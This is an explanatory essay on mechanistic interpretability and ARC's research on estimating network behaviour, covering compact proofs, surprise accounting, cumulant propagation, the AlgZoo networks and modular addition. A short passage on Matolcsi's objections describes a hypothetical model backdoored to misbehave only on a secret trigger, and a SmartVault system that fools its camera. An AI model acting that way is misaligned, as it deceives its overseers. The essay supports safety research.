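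Suppose a model's task is to output the largest number in a list, and its parts are labelled as attending more to larger numbers and copying the number attended to. Whether a model that only attended and copied would answer correctly depends on how much more weight a larger number gets. If each step up multiplied the weight by 1.1, both labels would still hold, but three 30s would outweigh one 40, because 1.1¹⁰ is only about 2.6, and the model would answer "30". If each step multiplied the weight by 3.44, even three 39s would lose to one 40. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports an average factor of about 3.44 across 151 models trained on this task from different random starting weights. Inferring a model's accuracy from the labels requires numbers like this one and a limit on the effect of everything the labels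 leave out.

### Guaranteeing a minimum accuracy

On average, the 151 models were right on 99.92% of inputs. Gross and colleagues could establish this exactly by running all 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Running every input counts as a proof, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and would be infeasible for a model that reads whole paragraphs. At the other extreme, proving that a model is at least 0% accurate takes no computation. Gross and colleagues looked for proofs between these extremes that were short enough to be practical but still guaranteed a useful accuracy.

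Each of their proofs has a procedure that calculates a number from a model's weights, and a general argument that, for any model with the same design, this number never exceeds that model's accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of operations in the procedure.

One proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers does roughly no more damage than the worst of them would alone. To show that the model gets (5, 9, 40, 12) right, it is enough to check simpler inputs such as (5, 5, 40, 12) and (9, 9, 40, 12). Each simpler input keeps the largest number and the last number, where the model produces its answer, and contains at most one other number. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³. An even shorter proof uses the finding that the attention a number receives depends on its size and hardly at all on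 the last number. It groups all sufficiently small numbers together and assumes the worst case for what the model copies from them.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour fully, if the structure assumed in the proof is right. Running every input assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores to measure for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers in total.

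A good result is a proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the true one and takes far less computation than running the model on every input. The proof of the 95.3% guarantee takes about four million times fewer operations than the full check, so it must rely mostly on knowledge of how the model works. The missing 4.6 percentage points come from inputs on which the proof can't rule out a mistake, though the model gets nearly all of them right.

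Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees tended to be tighter for models whose weights matched the explanation more closely, so the tightness of a guarantee can also be used to judge an interpretation. The researchers acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight about the models, and that they couldn't do much to shorten the part about copying.

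The main difficulty is bounding how small errors combine. The attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices together, and the product is almost entirely one pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", which is about 620 times as strong as the next. But a short proof has to avoid multiplying out the matrices. When Gross and colleagues instead simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the most damaging way, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

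This problem gets worse as models grow. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points, and 100 neurons each contribute an unexplained error of 0.1 in either direction. All 100 errors could count against the right answer, for a total of 10, so a proof can't guarantee that it stays ahead. If the directions are independent, the total is typically around √100 × 0.1 = 1, and the errors overturn the lead only about 0.1% of the time. With 10,000 neurons and errors of 0.01 each, the typical total is still 1, but the worst case is 100. Further layers can magnify the worst case. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up, in which case a proof would have no basis for ruling out the worst case.

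### Counting the coincidences that remain

ARC, which funded the work on compact proofs, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes *heuristic explanations* instead. A heuristic explanation gives a best guess based on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. The guess for the 100 neurons would be a 0.1% failure rate, until someone noticed that the errors had a common cause.

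Mathematicians reason like this about the digits of π, and someone reading the weights of a curve detector does the same when assuming that no "anti-curve" neuron cancels its input. ARC also worked out a heuristic explanation for the model that finds the largest of four numbers, whose estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees did, but unlike the guarantees, the estimates could be wrong.

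An explanation that can be wrong needs a different kind of score. ARC's is called *surprise accounting*, and it measures surprise in bits. Something that had a probability p of happening by chance carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The score is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

An explanation can be scored by adding two terms, where a lower total is better. The first term counts the coincidences in the explanation. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still seem to someone who knew the explanation.

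ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves each read all eight inputs and have seven AND or OR gates arranged in a tree. A final gate combines their results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

| What someone has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
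| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs had a one-half chance of being TRUE, so each carries one bit of surprise. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so knowing that the final gate is an OR reduces the surprise to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, per input. Specifying that gate takes one bit, because it could have been an AND.

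The next step is to account for the NOT gates. At the inputs, one half of the circuit has a NOT exactly where the other doesn't, and in later layers the NOTs in the two halves match. The halves therefore tend to disagree, with a correlation of −0.125 at the final gate, which raises the estimated chance of TRUE from 75% to about 78%. The last step is to notice that every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other. This makes the bottom half the exact opposite of the top half, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

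A table listing all 256 outputs would take 256 bits to write down and leave none unexplained, so it scores no better than having no explanation. However, a table might be the best possible explanation of a network that has memorised unrelated facts.

The NOT pattern lowers total surprise by only 0.08 bits, even though nobody could reach the 23-bit explanation without it. ARC hoped to find explanations of neural networks by gradually adjusting candidate explanations to reduce total surprise. A search like that could easily discard the NOT pattern before reaching the 23-bit explanation.

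We can check whether an explanation is complete by comparing the number of bits it accounts for with the number of bits of selection that produced the behaviour. ARC's researcher chose the top half of the circuit at random and then built the bottom half as its opposite. If all the gates were random, the 23 choices in the explanation would all come out right in about one circuit in 2²³, or 8.4 million. Building the circuit therefore took 23 bits of selection. The explanation accounts for all 23, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

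Surprise accounting is much harder to do for a trained network. We know how much selection went into the circuit because someone recorded how they built it, whereas training adjusts billions of weights at once and most of the changes may not matter. The number of bits an explanation needs also depends on the list of alternatives. "The final gate is an OR" needs one bit only because there were two kinds of gate, and nobody has a comparable list for the parts of a language model. For now, surprise accounting is more useful as a definition of full understanding than as a way to measure it.

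### Matching random sampling

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) more recent measure is easier to apply because it requires only an error and a computing budget. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and take the mean, which gives a squared error of about the output's variance divided by N. Under ARC's standard, an explanation must let an algorithm estimate the average at least as accurately in the same time. ARC conjectures that such an explanation always exists, and calls this the *matching sampling principle*.

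In the formal version, a network M with weights θ takes a question c and a random input x, and we want its average output over x. The explanation is a string of advice, π. An estimator G uses the weights and the advice to work out the answer, and the tolerance ε sets its budget. The principle states that for every network design M there is an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, there is advice π whose length is at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, and for every ε > 0:

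- G(θ, π, c, ε) takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- The average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − mean of M over x)² is at most ε² times the average over c of the variance of M over x.
- G is mechanistic.

If ε is 0.01, the budget is about 10,000 runs. For a yes-or-no output that is "yes" half the time, the variance is 0.25, so the typical error can be at most √(0.0001 × 0.25) = 0.005. The same estimator must work for every network of a given design, and the same piece of advice must work for every question and every budget.

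"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but Winer explains it as a rule that the estimator must never assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose the advice gives a network's average output as 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it updates only the 100 tested cases and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest. It can give 1 only if the advice includes a reason why the output is always 1.

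This seems perverse for an ordinary network but makes more sense for one that might behave well on every input people are likely to try. The estimator may still choose at random which cases to examine, as long as it doesn't generalise from them.

Understanding structure helps most when the behaviour is rare. In ARC's example, a model's output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs, or more than 30 years at a billion runs per second. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately with about a million runs and multiply the results, using around 3 million runs in total.

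The saving requires the conditions to be independent. If two of them always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻¹², a million times higher, and three million runs of the whole system would almost certainly not reveal the mistake. The example is also simplified, because estimating each condition by sampling breaks Winer's rule. A fully mechanistic estimator would have to derive the one-in-a-million figures as well.

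In 2025, ARC found mechanistic estimators that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random point satisfies many random linear inequalities at once. A more substantial result about neural networks followed in May 2026.

### Predicting wide random networks from their weights

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks made of the ordinary layers of neurons described at the start, with random, untrained weights. The inputs are drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). An algorithm receives the weights of one such network and has to estimate its average output without running it on any input.

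*Cumulant propagation* calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. *Cumulants* are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, the third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth measures how heavy its tails are. Groups of neurons also have joint cumulants, such as the covariance of a pair. A Gaussian distribution's cumulants beyond the second are all zero, so the higher ones describe how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian.

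A tiny network shows how this works and where the errors come from. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

A = max(0, x₁),  B = max(0, x₂),  output = max(0, A − B).

A and B each have a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, by a standard formula. Since A and B are independent, A − B has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If A − B were Gaussian, the average output would be 0.399 × √0.682 = 0.329.

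The true average is 0.282, so this estimate is 17% too high. The error arises because A − B isn't Gaussian. For example, it is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, whenever both inputs are negative. Correcting for the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313, but increasing the width helps much more. If the output neuron added up 100 independent copies of A − B instead of one, the total would be so close to Gaussian that even the uncorrected estimate would be only about 0.05% too high.

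Wu and colleagues worked out which cumulants to track, and to what order, so that the error shrinks predictably as networks get wider. With n neurons in each layer, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ. This required two technical adjustments, and without them the error stopped shrinking with width. They also found a compact way to store the higher cumulants, and proved that with it their algorithm reaches a given small error n times faster than sampling, for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently wide networks. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, not the usual max(0, x), but their experiments with max(0, x) agreed with the theory.

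In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, because Wu and colleagues did not seriously try to optimise the code.

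The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last step of a four-layer network with a test that outputs 1 if a neuron's total is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the small probability that the total exceeds 3. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples would take, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would have only about a 1% chance of seeing such an event, and it does worse than guessing zero.

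Wu and colleagues also repeat ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can match *any* estimation procedure if it has access to the process that selected the network. If the conjecture is true, one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. A result about random networks is weak evidence for such a strong conjecture.

### What happened when others tried

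In May 2026, ARC also invited outsiders to improve on these algorithms by launching the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests. Entrants could use any method to estimate the average outputs of random networks within a fixed budget of operations. In its announcement, ARC said that its own methods broke down as networks got deeper, but that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether.

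The first main phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Submissions for the second phase closed on 17 October 2026.

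Many of the strong entries in the first phase chose their inputs carefully instead of at random. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one that ran every network on the same fixed set of evenly spread inputs. Its score, which combines error with the amount of computation used, was 4.2 times better than that of ordinary random sampling on the 50 public test networks. Because the inputs were the same for every network, choosing them required no understanding of any particular one.

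jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, surveyed the entrants' write-ups with the help of a language model. At 32 layers, methods based on cumulants reached an error floor of around 9 × 10⁻⁷ on the contest's scale, compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for ordinary sampling. One team found a cheaper way to summarise the fourth cumulants and cut the error of a third-order method by 77%, but its estimates were still about eight times worse than those from the evenly spread inputs.

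Other results in the census are more encouraging for ARC. One entrant gave an estimator the true means and covariances at every layer and found that it would score 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, about twelve times better than ordinary sampling. The summary statistics therefore contain enough information, and the difficulty is calculating them accurately through 32 layers. Another entrant proved, for an idealised infinitely wide network, that the evenly spread inputs are within about 0.02% of the best that any fixed set of that size can do with non-negative weightings. Further gains will probably have to come from arithmetic that takes less compute or from using the weights of the particular network.

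Several successful entries combined the two approaches. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a second-phase entry, took a weighted average of the estimates from covariance propagation and sampling, and did better than either alone. All these scores come from public test networks, whereas AIcrowd awards the score prizes after rerunning entries on new ones. The first-phase results are still evidence against ARC's expectation about which methods would win at the depths used in the contest. They don't refute the matching sampling principle, because there may be a better estimator that nobody has found.

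### From random networks to trained ones

Random networks have no learned structure, so the advice can be empty, and it is nearly always safe to assume that nothing unusual connects one neuron with another. Trained networks are harder, and they are the case that matters. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result for random networks to the first step of a proof by induction. The remaining step would be to update the advice each time training changes the weights.

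Training can create patterns that the usual cumulants miss. Suppose two neurons each output 1 or −1 at random, and a third outputs their product. Every mean is 0, and no pair of neurons is correlated. An estimator that tracked only means and covariances would put the chance that all three output 1 at one in eight, but it is one in four. A third-order cumulant would reveal this pattern. But a trained network could contain a pattern involving ten neurons at once, and a layer of 1,000 neurons has about 10²³ groups of ten. No algorithm could track them all, so the advice would have to identify the few that matter.

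Nobody knows how to write such advice in general. ARC has made progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer where training changes only the weights after that layer, but it had not fully solved even this case by late 2025. Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who wrote *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, doubts that the plan can succeed even in principle. A model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because of facts about the world, and nothing inside the model can explain those facts any further. But if an explanation can take some regularities as given, it might also take "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, which is what people want explained. Allocating an explanation's capacity is a problem here too. A search could use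 up its whole budget deriving the law of gravity from facts about apples and the Moon, a connection the model itself had never made, and never reach the part of the model that produces deception.

ARC's 2026 reply removes one of these problems, at least in theory. ARC now imagines a family of estimators, one for each computing budget. The advice describes only the structure that training put into the model. An estimator with a larger budget works out more of the unstructured details, so nobody has to decide in advance which details the advice should explain. ARC also no longer wants to assume any fact about pure computation. If losing the queen makes a chess-playing model far less likely to win, the estimator should be able to derive this.

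The reply does not resolve the "Barack Obama" example, because facts about the world still have to come from data. ARC hopes to learn simple facts about the data and derive the model's behaviour from them. It argues that "this model always behaves well" is too complicated to count as a simple fact. This is plausible, but someone still has to decide which facts about the data to learn, and ARC has set that problem aside until it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

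Matolcsi's other objections would apply even to a very accurate estimate. A model could be set to misbehave only when it sees the factors of a particular huge number that nobody has factored. An accurate estimate of the probability of misbehaviour would then be practically zero until someone published the factors. An explanation can also be accurate and still leave out what people need to know. "The system is competent, and its goal is for the camera to show a diamond" predicts the SmartVault's videos well, whether the system guards the diamond or tapes a photograph of it over the lens.

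A mathematician who reviewed ARC's programme in August 2026 judged the work on estimators solid but the route from there to safety unclear. ARC has no concrete proposal for estimating rare failures on real-world data, or for detecting outputs that look good for the wrong reasons. Winer largely concedes the point about detection, writing that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined conjecture. Winer plans to learn about real-world data by sampling, arguing that nature, unlike a trained model, has not been optimised to fool anyone. The reviewer replied that this is becoming less true, since other AI models produce a growing share of the data.

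The reviewer also saw the result as an advance in AI capabilities as much as in safety, because the same estimates can be used to train networks. So far, that use is mostly potential. Wu and colleagues successfully used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another one, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They think this may be because their guarantees hold for random networks, and a network stops being random as soon as training begins.

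## Explaining small networks completely

Nobody has a general way to write down the structure that training puts into a network. When a network is small enough, though, a researcher can read every weight and try to account for all of them. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks for trying this. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Llama 3.1 8B has more than five million times as many parameters as the largest of them.

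ARC believes it more or less fully understands one network with 32 parameters. It put substantial effort into understanding another with 432 parameters, but failed. ARC thinks the more ambitious interpretability researchers have worked too much on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

The networks ARC studied longest have to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For 3, 1, 5, 2, the answer is the first position. These networks are *recurrent*, meaning that they read one number at a time and use the same neurons at every step. Each neuron takes in the new number together with all the neurons' activations from the step before. If h is the list of activations and xₜ is the number at step t, then

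hₜ = max(0, W hₜ₋₁ + u xₜ), starting from h₀ = 0

scores = V hₙ

The weights in W feed the old activations back in, those in u bring in the new number, and those in V turn the final activations into one score for each position. The network's answer is the position with the highest score. With m neurons and n numbers, the network has m² + m + mn weights and no other parameters. The numbers in the list come independently from a bell curve centred on 0. As an explanation of a network, ARC wants a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy.

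### Ten parameters

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has two neurons and reads two numbers, x and then y. Its task is to pick the second-largest, which for two numbers is the smaller one. It picks the wrong one about once in 13,000 tries.

Rescaling a neuron, as we did in the edge classifier, leaves the outputs unchanged. ARC uses this freedom to set the weights in u to exactly +1 and −1. After the first number, the two activations are A = max(0, x) and B = max(0, −x). After the second, they are

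A′ = max(0, y − aA + bB)

B′ = max(0, cA − dB − y)

In the trained network, a and d are between 0 and 1, while b and c are at least 1. The score for the second position minus the score for the first is qB′ − pA′, where p and q are positive. This difference should therefore be positive when x is larger and negative when y is larger.

If all six of these numbers were 1, the network would be the two-neuron edge network from earlier, in the version that subtracts one activation from the other. A − B always equals x, so A′ would be max(0, y − x), B′ would be max(0, x − y), and the difference in scores would be x − y. ARC points out that a network built by hand along these lines is right every time.

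The trained weights are less tidy, but we can still check every case. Suppose x is positive, so that A = x and B = 0. The neurons active at the end then depend only on where y lies.

| Where y lies | Active neurons | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|
| above cx | A′ | p(ax − y) |
| between ax and cx | A′ and B′ | (pa + qc)x − (p + q)y |
| below ax | B′ | q(cx − y) |

In the first row, y is larger than x and the difference is always negative, as it should be. In the last row, x is larger and the difference is always positive. The network can make mistakes only in the middle row, which includes the inputs where x and y are close. It is exactly right there if pa + qc equals p + q, because the difference is then a multiple of x − y. The same reasoning gives three more cases when x is negative, for six in all. ARC found that in both middle cases the two coefficients agree to about one part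 in 2,048 (2¹¹).

This is enough to work out the error rate. Each pair (x, y) can be plotted as a point on a plane. The network should change its answer at the diagonal x = y, but the small mismatch tilts its boundary away from the diagonal by about half of 1/2,048 of a radian in each of the two middle cases. The network is wrong in the two thin wedges between the boundary and the diagonal. Because the inputs come from independent bell curves, every direction from the origin is equally likely, so the error rate is the wedges' share of the full circle. That share is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. This deduction takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

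ARC also scored the explanation by surprise accounting. Checking the signs of the ten parameters, and whether each weight in W was larger or smaller than 1, cost 14 bits. Checking which coefficient was larger in each of the four outer cases cost 4 more. Finding two coefficients equal to one part in 2¹¹ costs 11 bits, and this happened twice, for another 22. The total is 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. (The table suggests that the 4 bits are unnecessary, because the outer cases follow from the signs and sizes already checked.)

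ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection that training did, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal to get such a low error rate. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. But nobody measured the amount of selection directly, which would be possible for the circuit that ARC's researcher built by hand.

### Thirty-two parameters

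Checking every case becomes impractical as the list gets longer, because the number of cases grows exponentially and each one checked adds to the surprise. The weights limit how much surprise a full explanation can contain. If each weight takes 32 bits to store, the network with 432 parameters takes about 14,000 bits, so an explanation with one bit of surprise for each of 15,000 cases would contain more than training could have put into the weights. Checking every case would also take too much computation to compete with sampling.

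The network with 32 parameters has four neurons, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Even for this network, ARC considered a full list of cases inadequate, so it looked for approximate symmetries in the network, which let one calculation stand in for several. Reversing the sign of all three numbers leaves the task's right answer unchanged, because the second-largest of three numbers is also the second-smallest. If a network had this symmetry too, and treated each list and its sign-reversed version identically, a researcher would need to analyse only half the lists. If it treated them almost identically, the researcher could save nearly as much work but would have to estimate the resulting error.

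ARC produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which rely on different symmetries and so use different amounts of computation. Both are roughly as efficient as sampling. To make sure that a good result wasn't luck, ARC added noise to the weights to create many variants with different accuracies, then measured the average error across them. ARC thinks it has "more-or-less" a full understanding of this network, but is less sure than for the smaller one. It used the analysis to build a network by hand that is right 99.99% of the time, which is better than training achieved.

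### Correct labels for part of a larger network

The network with 432 parameters has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. There are far too many cases to check, so ARC looked for neurons that compute something recognisable, as interpretability researchers usually do.

Neurons 2 and 4 turned out to be almost isolated from the rest, in the sense that no other neuron feeds into them strongly. After rescaling, the weights between them are close to 1, −1 or 0. If we round them off, the two neurons update at each step as follows, with the old activations on the right:

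neuron 2 = max(0, neuron 2 + neuron 4)

neuron 4 = max(0, xₜ − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

Suppose that at some step the two activations add up to M, the largest number so far (or 0 if every number so far is negative). At the next step, neuron 2 becomes M, and neuron 4 becomes the amount by which the new number exceeds M, or 0 if it doesn't. Their sum is therefore the new value of M. Both activations start at 0, so this holds at every step. Neuron 2 stores the value of M from the previous step, and neuron 4 stores how much M has risen since then.

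Three more neurons use this result:

neuron 6 = max(0, neuron 2 − xₜ)

neuron 7 = max(0, neuron 2 + neuron 4 − xₜ)

neuron 1 = max(0, neuron 2 + neuron 4 + neuron 6 − neuron 7 − xₜ)

Neuron 7 computes how far the latest number falls below the largest so far. Neuron 6 computes the same thing but leaves out the number just before the latest one, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. Here are all five on the list 3, 1, 5, 2.

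| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

In the last row, neuron 7 is 3 because 2 is 3 less than 5. Neuron 6 is 1 because it leaves out the 5, and the largest remaining number is 3. ARC calls these quantities leave-one-out maxima. They help with this task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

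ARC extended the idea by hand-building a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima, one for each position, and is right 99% of the time. It has 22 neurons, six more than the trained network. The ten maxima are enough to determine where the largest number is and how big the second-largest is, but finding where the second-largest is takes further computation.

These labels are better supported than most in the field. They come from the weights and describe exactly what each neuron computes, and a short proof connects them to the weights. ARC still considers its explanation incomplete because it can't deduce the 95.3% from the labels.

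One reason is that the five labelled neurons are the easy ones, with few strong connections. Most of the other eleven are connected to many neurons, and ARC hasn't matched most of the trained network's neurons to anything in the hand-built one. The hand-built network therefore shows that leave-one-out maxima are a good way to do the task, but not that the trained network does it that way. This makes it weaker evidence than the hand-built curve circuit in InceptionV1, where Olah and colleagues replaced particular neurons they had already labelled.

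The other reason is that the real weights are only close to 1, −1 and 0, and the rounding errors can build up. If the weights feeding neuron 2 were 0.98 instead of 1, a maximum from the first step would pass through them nine times and shrink by about 17% by the end of the list, since 0.98⁹ is about 0.83. "Running maximum" would still be a fair label for the neuron, but the network might fail to distinguish the largest number from one 17% smaller, depending on what the other neurons do with the shrunken value. ARC did not track these errors, which matter more for neurons like neuron 1 that combine several approximate results.

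ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically, with as small an error as sampling achieves for the same computation. The network is so small that a thousand runs take fewer than three million multiplications, and they give its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic method would have to match that error with no more multiplications. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling on most of the collection's larger networks. It expects that a solution would have to combine labelled features with the case-checking it used on the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to do most of the analysis.

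### What readers found in the same network

Several readers attempted the challenge. In the comments on *AlgZoo*, one of them studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that their input from the previous step is roughly a multiple of the largest number so far plus a multiple of the second-largest. Both multiples depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. The formula fit with an R² of 0.992, though nearer 0.95 for some subsets.

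This agrees with ARC's labels for neurons 1, 6 and 7. A leave-one-out maximum is the largest number so far, or the second-largest if the largest is the one left out. The reader did not know how the weights produced the whole pattern or how the network tracks the second-largest number's position, and had not looked at ten of the other neurons.

A second reader, Martin Keane, first set every input number except the largest two to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. Removing almost any neuron badly damaged the network's performance, so it also relies on the eleven neurons without labels. Keane sorted the neurons into "comparators", "wave neurons", "bridge neurons" and a few special cases, and confirmed that neuron 7 makes a fairly pure comparison with the running maximum.

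Keane's account of how the network represents position differs from anything in ARC's labels. As the network reads on, its activations move along a spiral, and the angle they have turned through shows how long ago a large number appeared. The output weights convert this angle into a score for each position. The spiral has almost the same shape whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. A shift about a quarter of the spiral's size separates the two cases and moves the answer from the largest number's position towards the second-largest's.

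ARC said Keane seemed to be getting close and asked whether Keane could turn this into an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in runs. Keane then noticed that after a large number arrives, the pattern of active and inactive neurons over the following steps is quite stable. Once that pattern is known, we know whether each neuron outputs zero or its total, so every step is just multiplication and addition. All the steps after the second large number can then be combined into a single grid of weights, with a different grid for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy.

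This is progress on the mechanism, and it simplifies the final step because only two or three directions in the activations account for most of the differences in the scores. But the calculation includes only the two largest numbers, and with only those the network is always right, so the deduced accuracy would be 100%. The network's 4.7% error rate comes from the effect of the eight smaller numbers, which the calculation leaves out.

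Nobody seems to have met the challenge since. In its later posts, up to September 2026, ARC discusses random networks, other estimation problems, the contest and its overall research agenda, but does not announce a solution. ARC describes its analysis of the collection as a warm-up, because it ultimately wants an algorithm that produces such estimates without anyone labelling neurons. It calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

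ARC also argues that fully understanding networks like these is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a large language model, because language models can easily find the second-largest of ten numbers. This is persuasive if "fully" is meant in ARC's demanding sense. But someone who only wants to know whether a network tracks the largest number so far can already find the answer in neurons 2 and 4.

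### Two ways to add on a clock

If a meeting starts at 10 o'clock and lasts 3 hours, it ends at 1. This is modular addition, one of the first tasks for which researchers could describe a trained network's whole method. In a 2023 paper, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a small transformer did it with trigonometry. The network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, adds the two angles and reads off the result. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

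A network stores a point on a circle as two coordinates, cos α and sin α, so it can't simply add angles. It has to use identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

These require multiplying a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. An attention layer can do that because it multiplies the information it moves by weights that depend on the input.

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to do modular addition on a clock with 59 positions and found that some used a different algorithm. They call the known algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The standard transformers they tested learned the Clock, but when they fixed the attention so that it could not vary with the input, the networks learned the Pizza.

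The Pizza also begins by placing both numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. For 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock, this midpoint is at 15° and about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. For 11 and 2, which also add up to 1 o'clock, it is again at 15° but further out. For 6 and 7 it is at 195°, on the opposite side of the centre. So whenever two numbers add up to 1 o'clock, their midpoint is on the same line through the centre. Every other total has its own line, and together the lines cut the circle like a pizza.

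To read the answer, the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. It needs to treat the two ends of a line alike, which it can do by taking absolute values. A layer of neurons can compute the absolute value of z as max(0, z) + max(0, −z), just as our edge network did with A + B. The network doesn't need to multiply one input by the other.

The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos((α − β)/2)|, which is almost zero when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, making it hard to tell which line the midpoint is on. A network can get around this by using several circles that space the numbers differently. Numbers 29 positions apart on a 59-position clock are almost opposite, but they are almost next to each other on a circle where the spacing is doubled and the numbers go round twice. Zhong and colleagues found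 networks that ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel and combined their outputs, in effect by vote.

Both kinds of network give the right answer, so Zhong and colleagues identified a network's algorithm partly by how its scores respond to small changes in the inputs. In the Pizza, only the sum of the two points matters, so nudging the first point has the same effect as nudging the second in the same direction. The Clock multiplies the points together, so the effect of nudging one depends on where the other is.

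"Places each number on a circle" is a correct label for both networks, and a researcher who found the circle could easily have assumed that the network used the Clock. As with the edge networks, the same correct labels fit two different computations, though here both give the same answers. Which computation a network uses matters for predicting which sums it would answer with the least confidence, or what would happen if part of it broke.

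Zhong and colleagues then varied the width of the networks and the strength of attention, and found sharp boundaries where training switched from one algorithm to the other. Some networks used neither, and arranged the numbers along lines or looping curves instead of circles. Which algorithm a network learns can therefore depend on design details unrelated to the task.

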